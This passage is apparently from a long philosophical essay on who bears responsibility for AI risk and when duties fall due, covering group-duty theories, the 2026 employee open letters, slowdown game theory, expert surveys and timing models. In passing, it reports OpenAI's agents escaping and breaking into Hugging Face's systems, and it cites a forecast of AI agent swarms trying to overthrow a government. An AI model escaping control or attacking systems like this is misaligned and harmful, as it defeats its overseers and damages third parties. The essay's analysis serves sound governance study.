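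The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a separate dispute about how a group's responsibility passes to its members. It can't always be divided by the number of people present. Glover's fractions suit the bandits who each take one bean from every bowl, but not Held's strangers, because any two of the strangers could have prevented the death, and they would be no less responsible if ten more people had been watching.

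Stephanie Collins denies that unorganised groups can have duties at all. A duty is something an agent takes into account when deciding what to do, and a crowd has no procedure for deciding. In *The Tripartite Model* (2019) she sorts groups into three kinds:

- A collective has a decision-making procedure that can take moral considerations into account. Britain is one, and so is Meta.
- A coalition has no such procedure, but its members share a goal and are disposed to work together for it. Collins's example is conservatives in several countries who want to defend liberal democracy.
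- A combination is any other set of agents, such as "the international community".

Collins holds that the only groups that can have duties of their own are collectives. On her account, "The AI industry must slow down" is therefore not literally true, since the industry is a combination of rivals. She would read it charitably, as a claim that each company has a "coordination duty" to act in response to the others with the aim that they all slow down. According to a review of her book *Group Duties*, a person with such a duty has to respond to the other members as well as to the emergency itself.

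Collins's *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) deals with cases where only a collective could do what is needed and none exists. Individuals may then have a duty to "collectivise", meaning to take steps towards forming one. In *Beyond individualism* (2019), Collins argues that people must signal that they are willing to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately.

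The duty to signal solves much of the problem of the eight passers-by. Saying "I'll push if you will" takes almost no effort, and a person can say it before anyone else has moved. Someone who walks past in silence has therefore failed to do something she could have done alone. Once all eight have said it, the condition on each person's duty to push is met.

Schwenkenbecher objects that if each passer-by has only a duty to contribute, nobody ever had a duty to save the motorcyclist. If they had all walked away, we could have accused them of not doing their part, but not of leaving him to die, which is what most of us would want to say. She accepts that only agents can have duties and that nobody has a duty to do what they can't. But she applies the second principle to several people together, so if they can jointly do something, they can have a joint duty to do it. Each person must first find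 out whether there is such a duty. If there is, they must do their part. Otherwise, they must either help create the conditions for joint action or help in some other way, whichever looks more likely to succeed.

Collins and Schwenkenbecher both think the eighth passer-by should look round, call out to the others and then push, so it makes little difference to her which of them is right. They disagree mainly about what she has done wrong if she doesn't.

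Schwenkenbecher also says that joint duties between strangers are rare. She borrows a strict definition of joint action, on which each person intends that the group should act, intends to do her own part because she believes the others will do theirs, and knows that everybody believes this. Eight people around a car can meet these conditions by shouting to each other. Competing companies in the United States and China can't, so they probably have no joint duty to slow down today, though they may well have a duty to make it possible. *Individuals, society and the world*, a thesis on climate change, argues that people whose separate acts predictably add up to a harm have a collective duty to set up a global institution to deal with it, even if they share no intentions. That fits AI companies better, since none of them intends the race they create together.

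The duty to organise raises the problem of many hands again, because if any of a thousand employees could start organising, each can wait for someone else to begin. The problem is less serious when the first step is only to say that one is willing to act. A second person who says she is willing to help lift a car adds to everybody's confidence, even though her lifting would be wasted once the car was in the air. All thousand employees can therefore be required to speak up. But only a few people are needed to book the room, write the letter and check the signatures, and a principle that applies equally to everyone doesn't determine who they should be.

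### Young's four tests

Iris Marion Young's social connection model, set out in a 2006 article and in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), helps answer the question of who should do more. Young was interested in injustices that nobody in particular commits. Her example is Sandy, a single mother who loses her flat when the owner sells the building. Sandy can't find anything affordable near her job, and then can't raise the deposit for a place further away. The landlords, employers and officials she deals with all follow accepted rules, and some are kind to her, but she still faces homelessness.

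Everyone who takes part in the processes that produce such a result shares responsibility for changing them, on Young's account, and can meet that responsibility only by acting with others. She doesn't mean that they are to blame. She gives four considerations to help people work out how much to do and where:

- Power: how much influence the person has over the process.
- Privilege: how much she gains from it, and so how easily she could bear a change.
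- Interest: how much she stands to gain if the injustice ends.
- Collective ability: whether she belongs to an organisation, such as a union or a church, that she could use for the purpose.

The engineer has a little power and a good deal of privilege. She also has collective ability, since she works with hundreds of people who understand the problem and can reach them all quickly. She therefore has more reason than a lone programmer elsewhere to circulate a letter. Young also assigns responsibility by interest. The victims of an injustice have the greatest interest in ending it, so she includes them among the people responsible for changing it. By this test, hospital patients would have some responsibility for making AI safe, which is a less comfortable conclusion.

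Young's tests don't specify a particular act or a date, and she did not intend them to. In her foreword to the 2011 book, Martha Nussbaum objected to separating responsibility from blame. If Sandy's neighbours ought to take up her cause this year and do nothing, then by next year they will have failed to do something they should have done, and Nussbaum didn't see why we shouldn't blame them for it. The objection seems right to me only where the person had something definite to do, which may be why Young resisted it.

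### Two appeals from 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

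Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. They named an actor that can make decisions and an act that is fairly specific for an open letter, but they set no date. In Collins's terms, a coalition of employees asked a collective to help build another collective. Held, Collins and Schwenkenbecher would each recommend something close to this to people who can't yet act together.

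Employees turned to a government partly because companies can't easily arrange a slowdown among themselves. Experts told Nolan that the companies want a neutral body to check that it is happening and to hold everyone to the same rules. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, mentioned antitrust law as another obstacle.

Whether the companies need checking or enforcement depends on what they want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer both slowing down to both racing. In the assurance game, each side would rather slow down if it could be sure the other would too. The invented numbers below show what one company gets in each case.

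| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: slow | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: slow | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: race | 3 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth

> 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1,

so racing is better by 1 however much the company trusts its rival. Inspectors who could prove that the rival had slowed would change nothing. A government would have to add a penalty of more than 1 for racing. In the assurance game, slowing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, so the company should slow down once *p* is above one half. Here good inspectors may be enough.

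Many of the signatories say they would welcome a slowdown that everyone joined, as players in an assurance game would. But employees don't set their companies' strategy. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which is better evidence of the companies' positions, though supporting research into tools requires little sacrifice from a company. Axios also reports that Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its own training. This suggests that a company will stop alone when its own agents have just escaped, but not that it would do the same for a danger it shares with everyone else.

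The letter was the kind of signal Collins has in mind, and its strength depends on how many people signed it and what they committed to. On the first evening, Andrew Trask used staff numbers from LinkedIn to calculate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% of the three together. That is well below the 8–10% Jasmine Wang guessed, though LinkedIn is a rough guide to who works where. The signatories also included a much larger share of the best-known names, as thezvi notes.

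Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter's wording was too soft. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean that summer's security problems, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks this was deliberate and correct, because it let people who disagree about how bad things are sign the same letter. Both have a point. A vague letter collects more names, but signing it doesn't tell the others that you are ready to act with them.

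On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, said he expected humanity's choices over the next year to shape its future and thought it would be very hard to control an AI that improved itself without limits, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him rejecting the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. He wrote that a good outcome was possible but probably required "the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions" from its default path.

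Wang gave a rough timeframe but didn't say what should be done, and the actor he named cannot make decisions. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* points out that he didn't say whether Meta was on the default path. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, noted that Wang had neither promised that Meta would slow down nor called on the government to make it do so. Fithian proposed that training of new frontier models stop immediately and that a deal be negotiated with China. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari and Senator Bernie Sanders said that Congress should pause advanced AI development, which at least assigns the task to a body that can vote on it.

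The next day Wang wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all labs, "including our own", to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of making AI improve itself. This is a much more definite act. But Zuckerberg runs Meta, so he could limit its self-improvement research himself and publish the limit. He may fear that Meta would fall behind, and the prisoner's dilemma suggests that he might be right. Even so, if a company wants its rivals to change course, its duty to coordinate includes telling them exactly what it would do if they did.

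TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging the two companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on its use of AI. Either company could refuse alone, but the military could then turn to the other, as it was reportedly turning to both after Anthropic refused.

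### How to divide the work

Suppose everyone agrees that developers should test whether frontier models can be used to attack hospital networks, and that somebody has to build, run and pay for the tests. The candidates for this work are a developer, a government, an engineer, and a nurse who uses a model to write up her notes.

Writers on climate change have long debated how to share the burden of cutting emissions, and the ethicists who defend the argument from influence have applied five principles from that debate to AI. Effectiveness gives the work to whoever will achieve most. Equality gives everyone the same share or, on another reading, divides the work in whatever way makes the benefits and risks of AI more equal. Desert is usually about repairing harm one has caused, but most of the harm from AI lies in the future, so these ethicists base desert on creating risks and possible benefits.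 Need concerns how vulnerable a person is to AI. Ability covers knowledge, money, control and political influence.

Applied roughly to the hospital tests, the principles come out like this:

| Principle | Developer | Government | Engineer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | High | High | Low | Low |
| Equality of shares | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Desert | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
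| Need | Low | Low | Low | High or none |
| Ability | High | High | Medium | Low |

Equal shares of the work seem absurd here, since the nurse can't do a quarter of the testing. The proponents agree that differences in knowledge, power and money rule out complete equality. An equal distribution of benefits and risks would still depend on effectiveness and ability, because someone has to be good at achieving it.

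The main disagreement is about the nurse. In climate ethics, need is usually a reason to ask less of someone, so poor countries would pay little or nothing. But the proponents worry that people with no responsibility for AI will also have no say in it. They would therefore give vulnerable people more responsibility, to make others give them more influence.

This is a roundabout way to help the nurse. Their argument established that anyone with a responsibility must have influence, but the converse doesn't follow. The hospital could give her a say by putting her on the committee that chooses its software, without making her answerable for the model's security or adding work after her shift.

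The party that most deserves to bear the duty may also differ from the party most able to fulfil it. The developer creates most of the risk, but the government can impose the same tests on every developer, including those that would never volunteer. If the government is badly run or short of experts, the developer may be the better choice on both grounds, although it has the strongest motive to pass its own tests.

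David Miller's theory of remedial responsibility is useful for handling such conflicts. In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) and *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he asks who has a special obligation to put a bad situation right. He looks for a connection between the person in trouble and a possible helper, and describes six kinds of connection across the two works. Suppose an attacker has used the model to shut down the hospital.

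- Moral responsibility: the attacker is culpable, and so is the developer if it knowingly skipped a test.
- Outcome responsibility: the developer chose to release the model, so it may have to bear some of the costs even if it did nothing wrong.
- Causal responsibility: the engineer's code was part of the chain of events.
- Benefit: the developer profited from the model, the engineer drew a salary, and the nurse saved time on her notes.
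- Capacity: the developer's security staff and the government's can restore the network fastest.
- Community: the government has special ties to its own citizens, and the nurse to her patients.

Miller thinks any one of these connections can be enough to make someone responsible. When they point to different people, we have to compare how strong they are in each case, because he thinks no fixed ranking would give the right answers. That makes his theory realistic but easy to interpret in one's own favor. A developer will say that capacity matters most and that the government has more of it, while a government will say that outcome responsibility matters most and that the developer bears more of it.

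Part of the conflict goes away if we separate doing the work from paying for it. With patients on the wards, whoever can restore the network should do so, and those who caused the damage or profited from the model can pay later. Similarly, a government agency could run the tests, because it can treat all developers alike, and the developers could pay for them. The engineer would tell the agency what she knows, and the nurse would report faults. Miller's theory was built for people who are already in trouble, so to apply it before an attack, we have to consider the risk someone is creating instead of the harm they have caused. A company that sells a model to hospitals can hardly deny that it is creating some risk, though risk is harder to measure than harm already done.

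### When others do less than their share

Suppose four developers agree that they ought to fund the testing agency, which costs $400 million a year. A fair share is $100 million each. Then one of them refuses to pay. If *T* is the total cost, *n* the number of developers and *d* the number that refuse, the others can either pay *T*/*n*, as before, or

> *T*/(*n* − *d*) = 400/3 ≈ $133 million.

If three refuse, the only willing company would owe the whole $400 million.

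Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that a duty to do good shouldn't become more demanding because other people ignore theirs. Each person must do only what would be required of her if everyone complied. On this view, the willing developers owe $100 million each, however many refuse. Under Singer's principle, they should pay more unless they would give up something comparably important, because a rival's selfishness doesn't make the agency less important.

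Murphy's limit is hard to accept in an emergency. Two children are drowning in a pond, and two adults are standing beside it. One adult walks away. The other pulls out one child, which is his fair share, and goes home. Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), argues that there is a duty to do the share that others leave undone. The rescuer has been treated unfairly, but his complaint is against the adult who left, and it would be wrong to let the second child drown because of it.

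Murphy's view is more attractive when the demands have no end. A company that always makes up for its rivals teaches them that they needn't contribute, and it may eventually have to drop out. So if hospitals would otherwise go unprotected, the willing developers probably ought to pay an extra $33 million each this year and press for a law that makes the fourth one pay. The case for the lone developer paying $400 million is weaker, though it would be stronger if the agency were useless without the full sum, because then the developer's fair share would buy nothing.

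A company can pay a rival's share of a testing budget, but it can't slow down on a rival's behalf. If one company keeps racing, the others can't achieve what a general slowdown would have, even if they stop altogether. They can still do some of the work that the slowdown was for, such as developing defences for hospitals and sharing them with everyone, and they can keep trying to get the last company to join.

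### What experts and the public think

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a Delphi study to ask AI experts who should deal with the risks. Experts in a Delphi study answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and involved 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. For each of 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons, the experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible".

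| Actor | Median responsibility | Median vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 for nearly all risks | 3–4 for most risks |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 for most risks | Not summarised |
| Users | At most moderate | 4–5 for nearly all risks |
| Other people whom AI affects | 2–3 for most risks | 4–5 for nearly all risks |

The experts gave the least responsibility to the people they considered most at risk. One argued that affected people have neither the agency nor the leverage to reduce the risks, and that making them responsible would misplace accountability. This is how climate ethics usually interprets need, but it conflicts with Young's view. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same separation exists in aviation, where passengers are the most vulnerable and engineers and regulators work to prevent harm. In aviation, however,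 mandatory standards and liability give those responsible a reason to act.

The ratings are ambiguous because the survey defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's obligation to lead, its capability, and its causal influence. Suppose an expert thinks that a government ought to deal with cyberattacks and is able to, but does nothing to cause them. She has to combine two high scores and a low one into a single number, and someone reading a 4 can't tell how she did it. The paper's introduction also describes causal influence as allowing harm by failing to act, while the definition given with the results describes it as causing or contributing to harm. A government could score very differently on the two.

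Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate who could act, who should act and who would be pivotal. So their results can't show where these differ, which a developer and a government need to know when each is waiting for the other. The low ratings for affected people are ambiguous for the same reason. They may mean that these people have no obligation to act, or only that they have no power, in which case the remedy might be to give them some.

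There are other reasons for some caution about the study. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was judged by between 34 and 163 people. About four in five experts came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The researchers also call users' responsibility at most moderate in their results but moderate to high for many risks in their discussion. None of this casts much doubt on the high ratings for developers and governments, where agreement was strongest. But the researchers warn that sharing responsibility among many actors can create an "accountability sink", in which nobody holds it, and two actors with a median rating of 4 or 5 are enough to create one.

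A 2024 Pew Research Center survey of over 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts suggests why people might want both. More than half of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. More than half of each group also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and the same was true of their confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

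AI researchers had similar doubts in 2019, when Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They put the most trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and very little in the military. The survey measured trust rather than who has a duty to act, and its results may be out of date. Scientific and international bodies also can't make a developer test its model. Governments can, but many people expect them to do it badly. A government that accepts the task will therefore have to let outsiders check its work as well as the companies'.

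## When the duty falls due

Suppose a government has agreed to test whether frontier models can attack hospital networks and must decide when to begin. If it starts now, its inspectors will write tests for models that may be obsolete before anyone runs the tests. If it waits two years, the inspectors will know much better what to look for, but by then hospitals may rely on dozens of AI products that are hard to withdraw.

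### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of what happens next: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

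Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, shares this worry about the most powerful AI. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. The figure reflects how many basic disputes about AI are still open, and he doesn't claim it is precise. He expects those disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course, and concludes that the time to pause AI development is now.

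Cotra (2026) points out in *Science and speculation* that science has strict rules about what counts as evidence, so scientists collectively reach the truth much later than some individuals do. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how far human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, probably about eighty years before there was anything like a consensus. A government that waited for as much agreement about AI could wait through many generations of models. But Arrhenius was right, and we would want to know how many early warnings were wrong before acting on them in general.

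Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues for a stricter standard of evidence. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it couldn't, and the first bomb test went ahead three years later. The article argues that claims about AI disasters need the same scrutiny, because we can infer little about how probable an imagined disaster is from how severe it would be.

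The article's example supports Irving more than it was meant to. The people who wanted to set off the bomb had to do the calculation, and the physicists finished it before the test. AI developers have no comparable calculation showing that their next model is safe. But uncertainty alone is not enough to support Irving's conclusion. Someone just as uncertain might prefer to spend this year building the means to pause, and to pause next year.

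Collingridge thought people could do a good deal about his dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which include keeping several options open and choosing technologies that people can correct when they turn out badly. He preferred many small units to a few large ones for this reason. A hospital that buys from three AI suppliers can disconnect one as soon as it learns of a fault, but a hospital with a single supplier may have to keep the faulty system running.

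People can also prepare to control a technology before they know what it will do. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as requirements for control, in addition to knowledge. A government can hire inspectors and pass a law that lets them halt the release of an AI model, even if it doesn't yet know which model they will have to halt.

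### Why work can be worth more later, or sooner

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work against dangers that might end humanity. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance which work will be useful. A researcher who spends ten years making one sort of AI safer may find that she chose the wrong sort, or that companies would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done decades too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

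Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. It is better to correct a wrong course before going far, and to learn a lasting skill at the beginning of a career rather than the end. Some efforts also grow over time, and Ord guessed that an hour spent recruiting people to a cause early on might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some tasks must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra workers can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure how much this last point mattered. Overall, he recommended building up people, money and influence first and leaving most research on particular dangers for later decades.

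When Ord gave that advice in 2014, he assumed from a survey of experts that most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Several forecasters now expect it much sooner. A researcher only five or ten years from the danger can see it more clearly, and a movement has less time to grow, so Ord's reasons now favour devoting a larger share of effort to specific work.

Resources saved for later may also disappear. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which argues for spending more now, names the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role. The foundation collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, and could make no further grants.

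*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to prepare for AI that comes soon even if it will probably come late. Only people working now can help make AI safe if it comes soon, whereas many others will have time to help if it comes late. The paper assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work, so an extra hour is worth half as much once the total has doubled.

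He compares a "soon" problem *S*, in which AI of roughly human level arrives within 20 years, with a "later" problem *L*, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. If *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* how relevant today's work will prove to be, and *r* all the work the problem will have received before it needs solving, then

> value of work on *S* ÷ value of work on *L* = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*).

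Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product of these medians puts the value of work on the earlier problem at about 3.3 times that of work on the later one, even though the researchers thought the earlier problem much less likely.

In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumes that work done today attracts more work in the future. The comparison then depends only on the ratio of the two problems' probabilities and the ratio of the work each has already received. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models.

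Only five to eight people supplied each estimate, and their answers for the last ratio in the formula ranged from 1.4 to 30, so the outputs deserve little weight. The formula is now more useful than the original numbers. Anyone who now thinks human-level AI is more likely than not by 2035, twenty years from 2015, has to replace 0.22 with a number above 1. With the other estimates unchanged, both models then favour work on the soon problem. But one of those estimates has probably changed a lot, because so many people have worked on near-term AI since 2015.

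### Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when it is better to postpone an irreversible step. Their usual example was developing wild land. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can copy them and the company can't recall the copies.

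Suppose the company could publish this year or next. From next year on, public weights will be worth 5 if attackers find no serious use for them, which has a chance of 80%, and −15 if they do. Keeping the weights private is worth 0. A company that looks only at the average will publish, since 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 1. But if a year of testing would reveal which case it is in, waiting is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, by the same reasoning as for the engineer's test before release. The difference of 3 is the option value of waiting, also called quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives it in general form. If *R* is the later value of having taken the step and *N* the later value of not having taken it, then

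> option value = E[max(*R*, *N*)] − max(E[*R*], E[*N*]).

This quantity can't be negative, because a person who gets the information before choosing can ignore it. Fisher also shows that investors calculate the same quantity when they value the option to postpone building a factory.

The company may still be right to publish at once. If *b* is the value of having public weights during this first year, publishing now brings *b* + 1 and waiting brings 4, so publishing now is better when *b* is above 3. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the option value as a tax on the irreversible step, which makes the step less attractive without forbidding it. A company that ignores the option value will publish this year however small the benefit.

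The OECD gives three conditions for this sort of value to exist: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. AI companies sometimes dispute the last one, saying they can learn how people will misuse a model only by releasing it. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for some development is stronger if only the development itself provides the information. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a firm has to drill to find out how much is there but can start with a few exploratory wells. A company can likewise offer its model to a few hundred customers over the internet and switch it off if they find a serious fault, so its need to learn is a poor reason to publish the weights.

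Option value favours the choice that keeps more possibilities open, and sometimes that choice is to act now. If the engineer wants to influence what a model learns about attacking networks, she can only do so before the training run ends, so waiting until then would be irreversible. Option value can therefore give a company reason to delay publication and also reason to begin its security research today.

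### A worked example, and the case for groundwork

Imagine that the engineer's team has a year of effort to spend on a safeguard. If the team spends it now, it lowers the risk of a disaster by 1 percentage point. If it saves the year of effort until 2028, it will have better tools and will lower the risk by 3 points, provided that the dangerous model hasn't arrived by then. Where *t* is the chance that there is still time, waiting is worth 3*t* points, which is better than acting now only if

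> 3*t* > 1, or *t* > 1/3.

A team that thinks it has an even chance of still having time later should therefore wait, even though it will be too late half the time. People tend to find this hard to accept because the team will look foolish if the model comes early, but if it comes later, nobody will notice that waiting led to a better safeguard.

Now suppose that the work in 2028 depends on detailed records of how today's models fail, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. Waiting is then worth nothing unless the team keeps these records, however much time there turns out to be. Keeping them takes a tenth of the team's year, which leaves nine tenths of its effort for 2028, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 3*t* = 2.7*t*. This is better than acting now if *t* is above about 0.37. In that case, the team has a duty to keep the records now, but no duty to work on the safeguard until 2028.

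The case for the records is stronger still if the team will get a fresh year of effort in 2028 whatever it does with this one. Then it can spend nine tenths of this year on the present safeguard, a tenth on the records, and all of its 2028 effort on the better safeguard. If the two reductions in risk simply add up, this plan beats spending the whole of this year on the present safeguard when

> 0.9 + 3*t* > 1, or *t* > 1/30.

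The team should therefore keep the records unless it is almost certain that 2028 will be too late.

These numbers are invented, but a lot of real work resembles the records. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, without which a future regulator would have nothing to enforce. Paul Christiano went beyond groundwork in three lectures, which Wiblin summarizes in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). According to the summary, Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters most. He expects much faster progress within a year or two and thinks a swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. On that forecast, developers may not have time to put these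 safeguards in place unless they slow down first.

Christiano's proposal also makes ending the slowdown conditional on having the means to stop. Groundwork needs an end point for the same reason testing does. The engineer's records count as preparation only if someone has said which safeguard they are for and when the team will build it.

### What forecasts can settle

Forecasters disagree about how much time is left, and they don't all mean the same thing by "AI has arrived". Ord's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, gives his own forecast along with those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its panel in April and May.

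| Forecaster | What has to exist | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Erdil | AI that fully automates remote work | 2045 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
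| Institute's experts | The same | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The medians in the last two rows are conditional. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, so the unconditional medians would be later. But the institute's definition is demanding, and an AI system could do enormous damage long before it outperformed nearly every accountant and architect.

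The medians don't show how unsure each forecaster is. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that his threshold will be reached within about a year and a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. Ord compares a government minister who picks the forecast he likes from such a range to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If experts give a 20% chance of an eruption next year, the mayor can't plan for a year without one just because the experts think that's possible too.

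Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance that his threshold falls in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. That leaves a 72% chance of still having time in January 2029, 37% in January 2033 and 24% in January 2037. In the simple version of the worked example, waiting was better if *t* exceeded 1/3. So even on Kokotajlo's short timelines, the team could postpone the safeguard until the start of 2033, but not until 2037. On Ord's forecast, waiting until 2037 would still be reasonable. The two forecasts differ on how long the team may wait, but neither puts *t* near the 1/30 at which the team could stop keeping records.

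Several other present duties survive the disagreement in the same way. Governments should train inspectors and give them legal authority to halt a release, and developers should record how their agents fail and test them before each release. These things are useful in 2028 and in 2045, and they take years to build. Ord recalls that ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that Dafoe was then trying to found and that now has hundreds of practitioners. Anyone planning work with so long a lead time can use a simple rule:

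> latest start = date of need − lead time.

Work on a new field of that kind has to begin by 2028 if society needs it by 2038, and had to begin by 2020 if society needs it by 2030. When the deadline is a median estimate, starting at the last moment leaves about an even chance of being late, so a careful planner would work back from an earlier year.

Forecasts help much less in deciding whether to pause all frontier training today, or whether the engineer should leave for a five-year doctorate. Ord thinks people in his own field may be too quick to dismiss slow projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. According to Wiblin, Ord called for a balanced portfolio in a later conversation, but agreed that work aimed at an early arrival has advantages, such as being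 more concrete and more neglected. A community can hold a portfolio more easily than the engineer, who has only one career.

The dates in the table are also the wrong deadline for the engineer's own problem, because an attack on a hospital could come before AI outperforms top experts at everything. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so it is already time to test whether such agents can enter a hospital's network, even if all five medians are too early.

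### Leaving problems to later AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI that speeds up research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, about new weapons, AI-assisted dictatorships, the ownership of resources in space and the moral status of digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave these problems to future AI systems, even if those systems will soon be better than people at research, and that there is useful preparation to do now.

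A problem can wait for better AI only if it does little harm before the AI arrives and no good option disappears in the meantime. A theory of what future people would want from distant galaxies can probably wait, since nobody will own those galaxies soon. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power probably can't wait, because the first group with a sufficiently capable system might use it before anyone else could ask such a system for advice. Rivals may also agree on limits more readily while none of them knows who will be ahead.

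Someone also has to be able to check the later AI's answer. A simple program can verify a proof that software has no faults of a certain kind, but nobody can independently check a plan for keeping AI under control if the only system clever enough to assess it is the one that wrote it. Developers who intend to hand over their safety research therefore still have to work out for themselves when to trust the results.

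Some of the work of protecting hospital software can't wait for better AI. Hospitals need to list their machines, agree with the makers on who may change the machines' software, and arrange for wards to work for a day without that software. Next year's model will very likely be better than an engineer at finding faults, but attackers will have a similar model at about the same time, and finding a fault protects nobody until the hospital installs the repair. Many hospitals run old machines that their staff can't update quickly.

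### Professor Procrastinate

Waiting makes sense only if somebody does the work later. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe someone who won't. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, and the best outcome is that he accepts the invitation and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although he could. If he declines, the editor will find someone slightly less qualified who will write it.

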